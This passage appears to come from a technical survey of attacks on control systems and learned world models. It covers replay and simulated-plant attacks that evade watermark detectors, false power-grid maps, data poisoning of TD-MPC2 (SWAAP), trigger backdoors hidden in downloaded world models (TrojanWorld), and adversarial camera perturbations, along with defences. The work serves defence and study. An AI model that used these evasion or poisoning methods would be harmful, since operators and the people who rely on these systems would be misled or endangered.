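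Their filter's average loss exceeds the ideal filter's by at most about η·log(1/η), multiplied by factors that depend on the system and by a term that grows as log log T. As the record length T grows from a thousand steps to a million, log log T rises only from 1.9 to 2.6. This bound is for a version that processes the whole record at once. For a version that predicts each state from the readings so far, the bound grows with log T. Both versions run in polynomial time, but they solve large convex optimisation problems, which may be too slow for a controller.

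Discarding readings that look too large is much simpler, and Chen and colleagues prove that such a filter works reasonably well if the system always returns towards 0. The filter fails if the state can drift far from 0. A random walk with steps of typical size 1 is usually about 100 away from its start after 10,000 steps, so the agent has to accept readings of that size, including false ones.

### When the attacker chooses the moment

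All the guarantees based on a probability p or η assume that the attacker's opportunities arrive at random. The attacker can't create an opportunity, though in several of these models it can let one pass. Faults and intermittent access might roughly fit this assumption, but an intruder with steady control of an actuator would not.

In their work on batch and streaming estimation, Kim and Lavaei defend the assumption that attacks are random by arguing that detectors catch and correct most attacks, and that only rare, sophisticated ones get through. This is a reason to expect few attacks, but it doesn't show that those attacks would be random. An attacker who knows the system well enough to evade a detector once could presumably do so several times in a row.

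In the scalar system with a = 0.5, an attacker who chooses when to act can corrupt the estimate of a with few attacks. Starting from 0, the attacker moves the state to 4, then to −4, back to 4 and finally to 0, using pushes of 4, −6, 6 and −2. The attacker then does nothing for six steps, during which the state stays at 0, and starts again. The attacker acts on 40% of steps, but every clean step starts from 0 and so provides no information about a. Minimizing absolute error therefore gives an estimate of −1 instead of 0.5. With a longer pause, the attacker could get the same result by acting on 1% of steps or fewer. This strategy fails if the opportunities to attack are random, because an attacker who leaves the state at 4 can't be sure of controlling the next step. Test inputs during the pause would also expose the true value, unless the attacker used more steps to cancel them.

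Feng and Lavaei assume that a minimum number of clean steps follows each attack, instead of assuming randomness. If a is 0.5 and at least two clean steps follow each attack, the agent recovers a exactly whenever the pushes add up to more than about 1.17 times the sum of the states from which the attacked steps start. A large push puts the system in a large state, which gives the next clean steps a lot of weight in the estimate. The end of the record is vulnerable because no clean steps follow an attack on the last step. An agent that updates its estimate at every step may therefore be wrong for a while after each attack.

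For state tracking, Chen and colleagues prove that no filter can give strong guarantees if the attacker chooses when to act. Suppose the state follows a random walk for 10,000 steps and the attacker may falsify 5% of the readings. The attacker leaves the first 9,000 readings alone, then replaces a random half of the last 1,000 with readings from an invented walk that branches off from the real one. Half of those 1,000 readings now fit each path, and nothing in the data shows which path is real. The two paths are typically about 45 apart by the end. Chen and colleagues' argument implies that the mean squared error over the whole record is at least 12.5 for any method, compared with about 0.6 for a Kalman filter with unaltered readings. Doubling the length of the record would double this minimum.

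An agent can limit the damage by learning from many separate runs of the system instead of one long run. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) assumes that an attacker can choose which runs to corrupt and change them in any way, up to a share η of the total. The attack adds a term proportional to √η to the error bound, so quadrupling the corrupted share doubles that term. Collecting more runs doesn't remove it, and the share that the method tolerates falls with the square of the number of state variables. But concentrating the attack in time doesn't help the attacker, because the bound already allows every reading in a corrupted run to be false.

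Redundant sensors can also protect part of the answer when the attacker chooses freely what to falsify. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025) gives an example with five unknown numbers, where s is the average of the first three and t is the average of the other two. Five sensors report s, t, s + t, s and t, and the attacker may falsify any one of them. If s is 2 and t is 3, the correct readings are 2, 3, 5, 2 and 3. If the attacker changes the first reading to 9, the agent can still estimate s as 9 from the first sensor, 2 from the fourth, and 5 − 3 = 2 from the third and second, and the majority is right. It can recover t in the same way. No single false reading can change the agent's conclusions about the two averages, though the five numbers themselves remain unknown, as they would even with correct readings.

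## How can an agent tell whether its observations are faked?

Comparing redundant sensors cannot reveal faked observations if the attacker controls all of them. In 2010, the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant spin until they tore themselves apart, while the control room saw normal readings. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack, then replayed them in a loop while the attack ran.

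A replay attack like this can pass residual tests. Suppose the agent in the scalar system plays u(t) = −k·x(t). The recorded readings fit the true equation when the inputs follow this rule, so when the attacker replays them, the agent computes the same inputs and gets the same residuals. Only the jump from the end of the recording back to its start can look odd. If k equals a, even that jump looks normal, because each state is then just the latest disturbance.

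### Learning the plant, then replacing it

In *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018) study an attacker who simulates the plant instead of replaying recorded sensor readings. The attacker can read and override both the sensor readings and the control signals but, unlike the agent, doesn't know the plant parameter *a*.

In the learning phase, the attacker watches for L steps, changes nothing, and estimates a from the states and inputs. In the hijacking phase, the attacker sends harmful inputs to the real plant and feeds the agent readings from a simulated one:

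v(t+1) = â·v(t) + u(t) + w̃(t)

Here â is the attacker's estimate, u(t) is the agent's response to the fake readings v(t), and w̃(t) is random noise with the same variance as the real disturbance. The agent computes residuals with the true a and raises an alarm if their average square differs from the noise variance by more than a tolerance δ. Under attack, each residual is w̃(t) + (â − a)·v(t), so in the long run their average square exceeds the noise variance by (â − a)²·V, where V is the mean square of the fake readings. The attacker escapes detection if the error in â is smaller than √(δ/V). With δ = 0.1 and V = 1, this is about 0.32.

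Watching for longer improves the estimate and so lowers the chance of detection. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that an attacker who uses least squares escapes with probability at least

1 − 2/(1 + δ/V)^(L/2)

For the same numbers, the bound is 23% after 20 steps of watching, 82% after 50 and 98% after 100. The bound can be far below the actual chance, which is roughly 80% after 20 steps when the noise has variance 1 and the controller nearly cancels the state.

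They also prove an upper limit that holds for any learning method. If a is equally likely to lie anywhere between −R and R, the attacker escapes with probability at most

(I + 1) / log₂(R/√(δ/V))

where I is the number of bits of information about a that the learning phase reveals. If R is a thousand times the error the attacker can afford, the denominator is about 10, so an attacker who has learned 4 bits escapes at most half the time.

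In simulations, an attacker who watched for 8 steps escaped detection more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording. This is probably because a short recording often has too much or too little variance by chance, and looping it preserves the error. Only about a quarter of 20-step recordings would have an average squared residual within 0.1 of the true variance of 1.

The agent can catch more attackers by lowering the tolerance δ, but this causes more false alarms unless it also collects more data. With 800 honest readings and a noise variance of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. Halving the tolerance while keeping the same false-alarm rate takes four times as many readings.

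Khojasteh and colleagues suggest that the agent could also make it harder for the attacker to learn by adding a signal to its inputs. In their simulations, random noise of variance 9 or 16 reduced the attacker's success, which they attribute to worse estimates of a. This explanation does not fit their formula. The noise makes the states larger, and because the attacker sees the noisy inputs, larger states make its least-squares estimate more accurate. They also make the agent's test more sensitive to the remaining error, and in the long run the two effects cancel.

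The signal with a proven benefit cancels more of the predicted next state, which leaves the attacker with less excitation to learn from. This lowers the paper's upper limit on the attacker's success but raises the control cost. The paper's example also computes the signal from a, so an attacker who knew the rule could work out a from the inputs.

### A secret in the agent's own actions

An attacker who controls only the sensor can still fake every reading if they know *a* and the agent's rule. They can work out each input the agent applies from the readings they have sent, and simulate the plant with their own noise. The fake readings then have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so the agent cannot detect them however much data it collects.

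Dynamic watermarking prevents this by making the inputs unpredictable. In the scalar system, it works as follows.

1. At each step, the agent draws a random number e(t) from a normal distribution with mean 0 and adds it to the action its rule gives. The attacker may know the distribution but not the draws.
2. When the next reading arrives, the agent subtracts the rule's action and a times the previous reading. An honest reading leaves e(t) + w(t).
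3. For the first test, the agent also subtracts e(t), and checks that the average square of the remainder equals the variance of w(t).
4. For the second test, the agent keeps e(t) in, and checks that the average square equals the two variances added together.

Suppose w(t) has variance 1 and e(t) has variance 0.25. The table shows the long-run averages for honest readings and several fakes.

| Readings | First test (should be 1) | Second test (should be 1.25) |
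|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1.25 |
| Simulated plant, noise variance 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Simulated plant, noise variance 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Simulated plant, noise variance 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Replay of old watermarked readings | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The attacker can adjust the simulated noise to pass either test but not both. Replayed readings fail the first test because they reflect old draws instead of the current ones.

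A cleverer attacker looks at the real state before choosing what to report. They can then compute the sum of the secret e(t) and the disturbance w(t), but they can't separate the two. If the sum is 1, their best guess is that 0.2 came from the secret and 0.8 from the disturbance. Let v(t) be the lie they add to this sum. To pass both tests, v(t) must be uncorrelated with e(t). Because the attacker sees only the sum, a lie that is uncorrelated with the secret is also uncorrelated with the disturbance. Such a lie can only increase the average square in the first test, so the attacker passes that test only if the lie's own average square is zero.

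Satchidanandan and Kumar prove this for any way of choosing the lies. If the system is also stable without control, meaning that a is between −1 and 1, the long-run mean squared gap between the reported and real states is zero, so the agent's view of its own performance is accurate.

The secret signal makes the state move more, raising the mean squared state by 25% in this example. A weaker signal disturbs the state less but takes longer to expose a fake. The last column below gives the approximate number of readings needed to detect a simulated plant, if the agent measures how closely the residuals follow e(t) and accepts about a 2% chance each of a false alarm and a missed fake.

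| Standard deviation of e(t) | Increase in mean squared state | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,600 |

### Where watermarks fail

A distortion with zero average power can still cause serious harm in an unstable system. Suppose a is 1.2 and the attacker sees the real state. The attacker shifts one reading by 0.01, then reports the real state plus a gap that grows by 20% at every step. Every later reading leaves exactly e(t) + w(t), so both tests pass. After 50 steps the gap is about 91. The agent holds the reported state near 0 while the real state moves further and further from 0.

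Both tests also use the true a, which an adaptive agent is still trying to learn. Suppose a is really 0.5. An attacker who knows this can use the real sums e(t) + w(t) to generate readings that follow the equation with a = 1.5. The agent concludes that a is 1.5, and the readings pass both tests for that value. If it then plays −1.5 times each reading, the reported state has a mean square of 1.25, but the real state's is about 2.9. So a watermark can show that readings respond to the agent's actions without showing that the agent has selected the right model.

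The method also depends on the watermark staying secret. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that an attacker who can read the control signal can put the watermark into the fake readings. Their agent is then protected only if the attacker doesn't know a, since an attacker who knows a and can read the control signal passes every test.

Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, note that watermarks also miss zero-dynamics attacks, in which the attacker's effect on the plant never shows in the measurements. Changing the plant's dynamics from time to time can expose these attacks, where the plant allows it. Porter and colleagues extend watermarking to systems such as cars, whose equations change as they move. The normal spread of the residuals changes too, so the agent rescales each residual by the spread expected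 at that moment. Porter and colleagues prove that this detects persistent replay attacks in the long run, but an attack that lasts a limited time may go undetected.

*On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Dey and Chatterjee, 2023) studies systems with hijacked actuators but uncompromised sensors. An attacker who controls every actuator and knows the system and its states can potentially avoid detection forever. Any actuators that remain uncompromised can add secret signals. The paper gives conditions under which the attack would then be detectable with certainty from infinitely long records, but it does not provide a practical test.

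### Why a probe can help here and hurt elsewhere

A watermark is a small random probe, and probing raised the largest deviation in Ho's worst-case game. Ho's attacker, however, pushes the real system, can respond to each input before choosing the push, and never falsifies a reading. A watermark would therefore have no false readings to detect in that game, but it would still move the state. Satchidanandan and Kumar consider an attacker who falsifies readings without knowing the secret watermark, in a system where the disturbances are ordinary random noise. They also measure average performance, which a small probe barely changes, whereas Ho measures the single worst deviation.

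An agent that faces both kinds of attacker has both drawbacks, and may also misread the tests. If an attacker could see each secret input and cancel it with a physical push, even accurate sensors would show no trace of the watermark. The sensors would then fail the tests, and the agent would wrongly blame them.

### A false map of the power grid

A power grid's control centre infers a map of connected lines from circuit-breaker signals, then estimates the voltages that best explain the meter readings. If the readings differ too much from the values those voltages imply, it looks for bad data. *On Topology Attack of a Smart Grid* (Kim and Tong, 2013) studies attackers who alter breaker signals and meter readings together, so that the false data agree with each other.

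An example power grid has three buses, or connection points, with a line between each pair. A generator at bus 1 supplies customers at buses 2 and 3. In a standard simplified model with identical lines, the power on a line equals the difference between the voltage angles at its ends. The angles at buses 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 1 and 0. The attacker wants to remove line 2–3 from the map.

| Data | True value | Value the attacker sends |
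|---|---|---|
| Breaker on line 2–3 | Closed | Open |
| Flow from 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flow from 1 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flow from 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Generation at bus 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Demand at bus 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Demand at bus 3 | 4 | 3 |

The original angles explain every altered reading exactly on the false map, so all residuals are zero. On the true map, the first two flows imply that line 2–3 carries 1 unit, which contradicts the reported 0. The control centre therefore has evidence for the false map and against the true one. If the attacker had changed only the breaker signal, the flow of 1 on a supposedly open line would have revealed the attack.

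Without measurement noise, false data pass the consistency checks exactly when some state of the false network would produce all the readings. The attacker must therefore be able to alter every reading that doesn't fit that state. *Topology Attacks on Power System Operation and Consequences Analysis* (Zhang, 2015) describes the simplest version, in which the estimated voltages stay the same. The attacker changes each reading by the difference between what the false and true networks would show at those voltages. To remove a line, the attacker sets its flow readings to zero and adjusts the readings at its two ends. Kim and Tong derive a necessary and sufficient condition for an undetectable attack by someone who sees all the meter and breaker data. They also propose a heuristic for attackers with only local data, and test their attacks on standard networks with 14 and 118 buses.

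The opposite attack hides a real outage. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) explains that the false readings must satisfy both of Kirchhoff's laws, which govern currents at each bus and voltages around each loop. This attack takes more work because the attacker has to invent a plausible flow. If line 2–3 were out in the example, its meters would read 0. The attacker would have to infer the angle difference from the other two lines, then report a flow of 1 and matching demands. Zhang's attacker infers the difference from meters along the shortest working path between the line's ends. In a test network with 24 buses, the attacker needed access to at most 24 of the 192 measurements. Over 1,000 trials per line, the control centre's residual test flagged these attacks less than 5% of the time, the false-alarm rate it allows.

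Checking whether the apparent demand is plausible would catch many of these attacks. Only 8 of the network's 38 lines were suitable targets, because the rest were critical lines, had an end with no customers, or would have required negative demand. In 60% of the feasible cases, the attack changed the apparent demand somewhere by more than half, which an operator would probably notice. Only about 4% of cases led to an overloaded line, and all of these changed demand by at least 10%. However, Zhang also designed attacks that alter both the estimated voltages and the map. These could hide an outage and overload another line while changing demand only slightly, so checking demand is not enough.

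### One channel the attacker cannot touch

Protecting a few well-chosen meters can rule out false maps. In the three-bus example, suppose the attacker cannot alter the flow readings on lines 1–2 and 1–3 or the demand reading at bus 2. The two flows show that those lines are live and fix the voltage angles. If line 2–3 were open, the demand at bus 2 would have to be 2, but the protected meter reads 1. The attacker therefore cannot remove any of the three lines from the map, even by changing every other reading. Kim and Tong prove more generally that no undetectable attack exists if the protected meters satisfy a condition they call a branch covering property.

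T&D World's *Smart Grid Integrity Attacks* reports that p + 1 secure sensors at carefully chosen places are enough to neutralise p attacks on meter readings alone. Bienstock and Escobar (2018), in *Stochastic defense against complex grid attacks*, describe attacks that combine physical actions with false readings. These remain undetectable even with sensors everywhere, because the attacker can alter what the sensors report. In their defence, which resembles a watermark, the operator changes voltages at random so that fake readings no longer match the network's response.

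Encryption helps protect a channel, but it doesn't stop the source from sending false data. Satchidanandan and Kumar give the example of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where a former employee caused a series of faults by issuing commands through its control computers. Tong (2013) concludes in *Man-in-the-Middle Attack on Power Grid* that operators need to supplement encryption and authentication with checks based on the physical system.

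A trusted sensor can help detect attacks even if it is much less accurate than the others, including the two attacks above that the watermark tests missed. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 2. In the unstable example, where the gap grows by 20% per step, the gap reaches about 6 after 35 steps, three times the trusted sensor's typical error. In the example where the attacker made *a* appear to be 1.5, the mean squared difference between the two sensors would rise from 4 to about 5.7, which a few hundred readings would be enough to detect.

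Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2019) combine a watermark with a trusted sensor in *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests*. In their example, a vehicle has an accurate satellite-based sensor that an attacker can falsify and a less accurate on-board infrared sensor that the attacker can't reach. The vehicle uses the satellite-based sensor until a watermark test raises an alarm, then switches to the infrared one.

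The vehicle must decide whether to switch sensors after a finite number of readings, but the original guarantees hold only as the number of readings approaches infinity. For disturbances of bounded size, Hespanhol and colleagues derive tests that raise only finitely many false alarms when there is no attack, so the vehicle eventually stops abandoning its better sensor without cause. After each switch to the crude sensor, the vehicle must keep using it for a minimum number of steps, because rapid switching can destabilise a system that would be stable with either sensor alone.

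## How are learned neural world models poisoned?

When the agent's model is a neural network, an attacker can use the gradients that train it to work out which false records would mislead the agent.

### Planning inside a learned model

TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots, compresses each observation into a list of 512 numbers called a latent state. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and others estimate rewards and the long-run value of a state. In the configuration that Hu and colleagues attack, the agent considers 512 sequences of three actions, some from a learned policy and the rest random. It predicts the states each sequence would lead to, then adds the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the final state. After six rounds of refining the best sequences, it takes the first action of the best one and plans again.

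*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues) describes DreamerV3's latent state as a memory of the past combined with an encoding of the present. The model predicts the present encoding from memory alone, then infers it again using the actual observation, and training reduces the difference between the two. The agent learns a policy from trajectories that the model generates, and at run time it only applies that policy to the current latent state.

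Small one-step errors can grow along these trajectories. If the scalar system has a = 1.2 and no input, and the model uses a = 1.25, the first prediction is 4% too high and the tenth is 50% too high. The planner also picks the highest-scoring sequence out of hundreds, so an error that raises one bad plan's score above that of the best good plan is enough to change what the agent does.

Hu and colleagues' tests of a walking humanoid fit this account. Their attack reduced the agent's return, the total reward it collects in an episode, from 855 to 594 with three-step plans and from 687 to 49 with six-step plans. Longer plans also hurt the unattacked agent, and each figure averages only ten episodes, but the pattern was similar when the planner considered twice as many sequences.

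### A nearby model that favours bad plans

The SWAAP attack targets a developer who trains a world model on a million unaltered transitions and then fine-tunes it on 5,000 more from a deployed robot. The attacker can alter the recorded next state in up to 10% of the fine-tuning transitions, but not the starting states, actions or rewards. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the network's weights and the training procedure, and has 50,000 unaltered transitions for reference.

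This is the two-level problem of the earlier attacks with one more step, because the data determine the model and the model then determines the plan. Hu and colleagues split it into two stages. In stage one, the attacker ignores the data and searches for a harmful model close to the truth:

minimise J(P, π*) + λ·L(M, P)

where π* is the policy that maximises J(M, π)

Here P is the real environment, M is the false model, and J(P, π) is the return that policy π earns in P. L is M's mean squared prediction error on real transitions. The first term is low when the policy that looks best in M earns a low return in P. The second term keeps M accurate on most transitions, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

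Calculating exactly how the best policy changes with the model would take too long, so the attacker keeps a policy alongside the model and improves it for 30 steps inside the model to estimate how far the original policy was from the best one. The attacker then adjusts the policy and the model together to lower the objective and close that gap. Hu and colleagues derive the gradient this requires, which shows that the predicted return rises when the model gives more probability to next states that lead to high rewards.

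In stage two, the attacker has to get ordinary training to produce something like this model. The attacker picks the transitions that disagree with it most and adjusts their recorded next states to minimise

(1 − α)·(1 − cos(g, g*)) + α·Σ (dᵢ − eᵢ)²

The vector g is the gradient from training on the poisoned data, and g* is the gradient that would move the network towards the false model. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way. dᵢ is how far the attacker moves next state i, and eᵢ is the clean model's prediction error on that transition. The second term therefore makes each alteration about as large as an error the model would make anyway. A higher α makes the attack harder to detect but weaker.

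Both stages together take one to two hours on a desktop computer.

### How much damage the altered records do

Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP on twelve simulated tasks. The table shows the average return in five of them. The "random target" attack uses the same second stage, but its target model is made by randomly rescaling the true next states. The last column shows what the return would be if the attacker could install the stage-one model directly.

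| Task | No attack | Random target | SWAAP | False model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

Across all twelve tasks, SWAAP reduced the return by 4% to 25%, with an average of 13%. The random target reduced it by 7% on average and did more damage than SWAAP in two tasks, pushing an object and stacking cubes. Searching for a harmful model therefore usually helps the attacker, but part of the damage comes simply from training the network on false data. In most tasks, installing the false model directly did much more harm, so the limit on altered records partly protects the agent.

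These results assume a cautious attacker. The walking result uses α = 0.99, and with α = 0.9 the return fell to 521. At that setting, altering 1% of the records reduced the return only to 844, while altering 30% reduced it to 242. Adding unaltered data weakened the attack, and the same 500 altered records among 25,000 left a return of 679. All these figures varied widely between episodes.

An attacker with less knowledge can also do damage. In a grey-box test, the attacker designed the poison using a model trained only to play soccer, while the victim's model was trained on many tasks and encoded observations differently. The victim's return fell by 19% in soccer and 18% in pushing. Hu and colleagues call this test preliminary, and it used α = 0.1, the least stealthy setting they tried. In a test on DINO-WM, a world model that works from camera images, altering 15% of the data reduced the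 success rate in a pushing task from 92% to 77%.

### Filters, running sums and trimming

A deviation filter discards records whose next state is too far from a trusted model's prediction. In the walking task, the average relative deviation was 0.090 both before and after poisoning, but 90% of the records in that average were unaltered, so it could hide a moderate change in the rest. In the cheetah task, the average rose from 0.028 to 0.034, which implies that the deviation of the altered records increased by about 0.06, or twice the normal deviation. A filter that checked records individually might catch some of them.

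CUSUM, a running-sum alarm, detects runs of slightly large residuals. At each step it adds the amount by which the residual exceeds a normal level to a total that cannot fall below zero, and it raises an alarm if the total gets too high. In the pushing task with α = 0.1, it caught 40% of the poisoned trajectories and falsely flagged 6% of honest ones. With α = 0.9 it caught only 8%, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

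TRIM repeatedly drops the worst-fitting records and trains on the rest. In the walking task it made the attack more damaging, reducing the return from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suggest that TRIM mostly dropped unaltered records, because the altered ones fitted well. Dropping a fifth of the data, all of it unaltered, would raise the altered share only from 10% to 12.5%. That increase seems too small to explain the result, so TRIM may also have removed the unaltered records that best contradicted the false model.

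A simpler check would catch the basic version of SWAAP, which changes a state where it ends one transition but not where it starts the next. A developer who keeps whole trajectories can find the alterations by comparing the two copies. Hu and colleagues therefore designed a version that changes both copies. With 5% of the records altered, it reduced the walking return to 784 but also raised the average deviation from 0.090 to 0.102.

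Developers can also test the model after fine-tuning. SWAAP raised the model's relative one-step error during operation from 0.080 to 0.171 in the pushing task and from 0.042 to 0.089 in a hard reaching task. The increase was much smaller for the walking dog, from 0.056 to 0.061. Part of these increases may arise because a misled agent visits unfamiliar states. Even so, checking each updated model on trusted transitions before using it looks more promising than filtering the incoming data, at least in the tasks where the error doubled.

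### Safe demonstrations that produce unsafe ones

Robot developers also use world models to turn a few recorded demonstrations into many synthetic ones. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies the original recordings. They show only safe behaviour, and a policy trained directly on them would be safe. But the attacker has slightly altered the video frames so that a known world model generates something dangerous from them.

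One attack targets models that generate a video from a few starting frames and a written instruction. The attacker adjusts the frames until the model's internal response to a safe instruction resembles its response to a dangerous one. Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large video model, using scenes that each contained one object dangerous to mishandle, such as a bomb among toys bound for a gift box. They generated 20 videos for each of nine objects and checked by eye whether the robot mishandled the object. The table shows the average share of videos in which the robot did.

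| Camera angle | Specific instruction | Vague instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 4% | 15% |
| Slightly different | 26% | 42% |

With unaltered frames, the share was about 1%. The attacker can choose the camera angle and the objects when filming, so a developer who writes specific instructions controls only part of the risk. With a vague instruction and an unfamiliar angle, the success rate was 100% for a gun and 5% for a bottle of oil.

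In many successful attacks, the dangerous object changed into the requested one in the video. A cheese grater, for example, turned into a steak just before the robot arm reached for it. The video appeared to follow the instruction, but a robot copying the movement would pick up the grater. The model's built-in safety filter stopped none of the attacks and did not even block a direct request to pick up a handgun.

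Rathbun and colleagues did not train a robot policy on the videos, because they contained physically impossible movements and the software for inferring the robot's actions was too inaccurate. They also allowed fairly large changes to the frames, which a careful viewer might notice.

They did demonstrate the full attack, from altered images to changed agent behavior, on a world model that predicts what follows from each action. The attacker adds a visible trigger object to some starting images and alters them so that the model's predictions break down unless the agent takes a particular action. A policy trained inside the model therefore learns to take that action whenever it sees the object. With 5% of the starting images altered, policies trained in DINO-WM reached their goals normally without the trigger but moved into a corner when it appeared.

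R2-Dreamer, a relative of DreamerV3, was harder to attack because it generated plausible trajectories even from an image of pure noise. The attacker had to alter 25% of the starting images and lower the predicted value of the other actions.

### A trigger hidden in a downloaded model

A supplier who trains the world model can poison it without tampering with the user's data. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier who publishes a model that behaves normally until a particular object comes into view. In the paper's simulations, the object is a magenta sphere that nothing can collide with, so it has no effect on the task. The attacker changes only the world model, not the policy or planner.

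Training adds three terms to the model's ordinary loss:

- While the sphere is visible, the agent should choose the attacker's target action. For DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, the attacker adjusts the latent state that the model infers until the unchanged policy responds with that action. For TD-MPC2, the attacker adjusts the predictions until plans that start with the target action outscore their strongest rivals.
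- If the sphere has not appeared, the agent should decide as it would with the original model.
- For a number of steps after the sphere disappears, the agent should still choose the target action.

The sphere was visible for about 16% of each episode. The table shows the typical gap between the agent's action and the target action in each dimension, then the share of the task return or success rate that the agent lost. The ranges span the averages for different sets of tasks.

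| Agent | Gap with a clean model | Gap while the sphere is visible | Gap afterwards | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.91–1.17 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.02–0.31 | 45–55% |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.93–1.19 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.01–0.38 | 47–90% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.75–1.02 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.70–0.98 | 6–45% |

The effect lasted after the sphere was gone in DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer because their memory carries information from one step to the next. In two of the four DreamerV3 tasks that Huang and colleagues examined step by step, the agent kept acting in nearly the target direction until the episode ended. TD-MPC2 mostly recovered once the sphere was gone because it makes new plans from a few recent observations. When the sphere stayed in view for a whole episode, TD-MPC2 lost 99.8% of its return in the task they tested.

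Without the sphere, the poisoned agents kept at least 98.8% of the clean agents' return, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal the attack. But the poisoned models had trained for longer, which may hide some loss of performance. In one set of tasks, TD-MPC2 did 27% better with the poisoned model than with the clean one.

Huang and colleagues tried three mitigations on DreamerV3 in an object-spinning task, where the attack reduced the agent's return by 50%. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean data, then retrains the rest. Removing 15% reduced the drop in return to 28% and weakened the effect after the sphere disappeared, but the agent still took the target action while the sphere was visible. SHINE identifies features that seem to drive suspicious decisions and retrains the agent to rely on them less. It left the attack intact and reduced the clean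 return by a third. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct the trigger and filter it out, had almost no effect.

These tests used one task, ten episodes per condition, and a simulated sphere. Real lighting and camera movement could weaken the trigger. Moving the sphere by two centimetres in a drawer-opening task reduced the attack's success in three of four directions, though the agent still lost at least two-thirds of its performance.

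### Attacks on the camera feed

An attacker can also alter what the agent sees at run time without changing the model. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARB4WM* on four Dreamer-style agents in 20 simulated tasks. The attacker knows the network and changes each pixel by a small amount, with one of five aims. These include making the policy erratic, lowering the predicted value of the current state, and widening the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one it inferred from the image.

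Timing mattered a great deal. The table shows the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four, in four tasks. The scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over the five aims and several perturbation sizes.

| Frames the attacker alters | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 52% |
| First half of the episode | 71% |
| Second half of the episode | 78% |
| Every second frame | 74% |
| Every fourth frame | 93% |

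Early perturbations do more damage than late ones, partly because the memory carries the error forward and partly because more of the episode remains. But if three of every four frames are clean, the clean ones largely correct the latent state. An attacker who manipulates the camera input must therefore keep intervening, unlike one who poisons the model during training.

### Rejecting surprising observations

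Zollicoffer and colleagues propose that an agent should ignore observations that are too surprising under its world model. For DreamerV3, they measure surprise as the divergence between the latent state predicted from memory and the one inferred from the observation. An agent with several sensors searches for the combination that gives the least surprise and ignores the others. An agent with one sensor checks how well the model can reconstruct the image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent tries a cleaned-up version of the image. If that also fails, it relies on its own prediction until a usable image arrives.

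In driving and navigation simulators, this preserved performance better than the alternatives under glare, jitter, blocked views and other faults. On Cosmos, it raised an average video-quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 when 75% of the input was corrupted. However, the faults were not designed to deceive the agent, and in the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always worked.

An attacker who controls one of two sensors and can estimate the model's predictions could exploit the method by sending observations that match them. Whenever something unexpected happens, the uncompromised sensor then looks more surprising, and the agent ignores it. The method also assumes that the model is sound. If the model is already poisoned, accurate observations that contradict it look surprising, so rejecting them would help preserve the false model.

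Zhang and colleagues' results suggest another weakness of the surprise test. Attacks that aimed to widen the gap between predicted and inferred latent states, which is what DreamerV3's surprise score measures, were the most damaging in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task. Attacks that aimed to lower predicted values were the most damaging in 32, and those that aimed to make the policy erratic in 28. Neither of these last two aims requires a surprising observation, although nobody in these studies measured whether such perturbations would pass the test.

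### Why the linear guarantees do not carry over

SWAAP alters only a tenth of the records, far below the one-half limit for exact recovery in linear systems. But the theorems behind that limit assume that the true model fits every unaltered record perfectly. A neural network only approximates its environment, so unaltered records also leave residuals, and SWAAP's alterations are about the same size as those residuals. Absolute error mainly limits the influence of large residuals, so using it in place of squared error would give little protection.

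In a linear system, a single matrix governs every state, so unaltered records from one region help correct errors in another. But a neural network can be accurate in one region and wrong in another, so an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the records in each region rather than in the whole data set. If only 600 of the 5,000 records show a robot recovering its balance, an attacker who can alter 500 records could falsify five-sixths of those 600.

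The linear theorems also assume that the attacker's opportunities arrive at random, whereas SWAAP's attacker sees the whole data set and chooses which records to poison. In the walking task, choosing the records at random halved the drop in return, from 93 to 46. A computer can also reliably find the linear model with the smallest total absolute error, but training a network can end at many different solutions, and fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker may know.

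### The tests that are missing

In a convincing test of a defence, the defender prepares for the attack, then the attacker redesigns it with full knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues did the second part for simple image filters. Compressing or smoothing the images recovered some of the lost performance, but less once the attacker took the filter into account.

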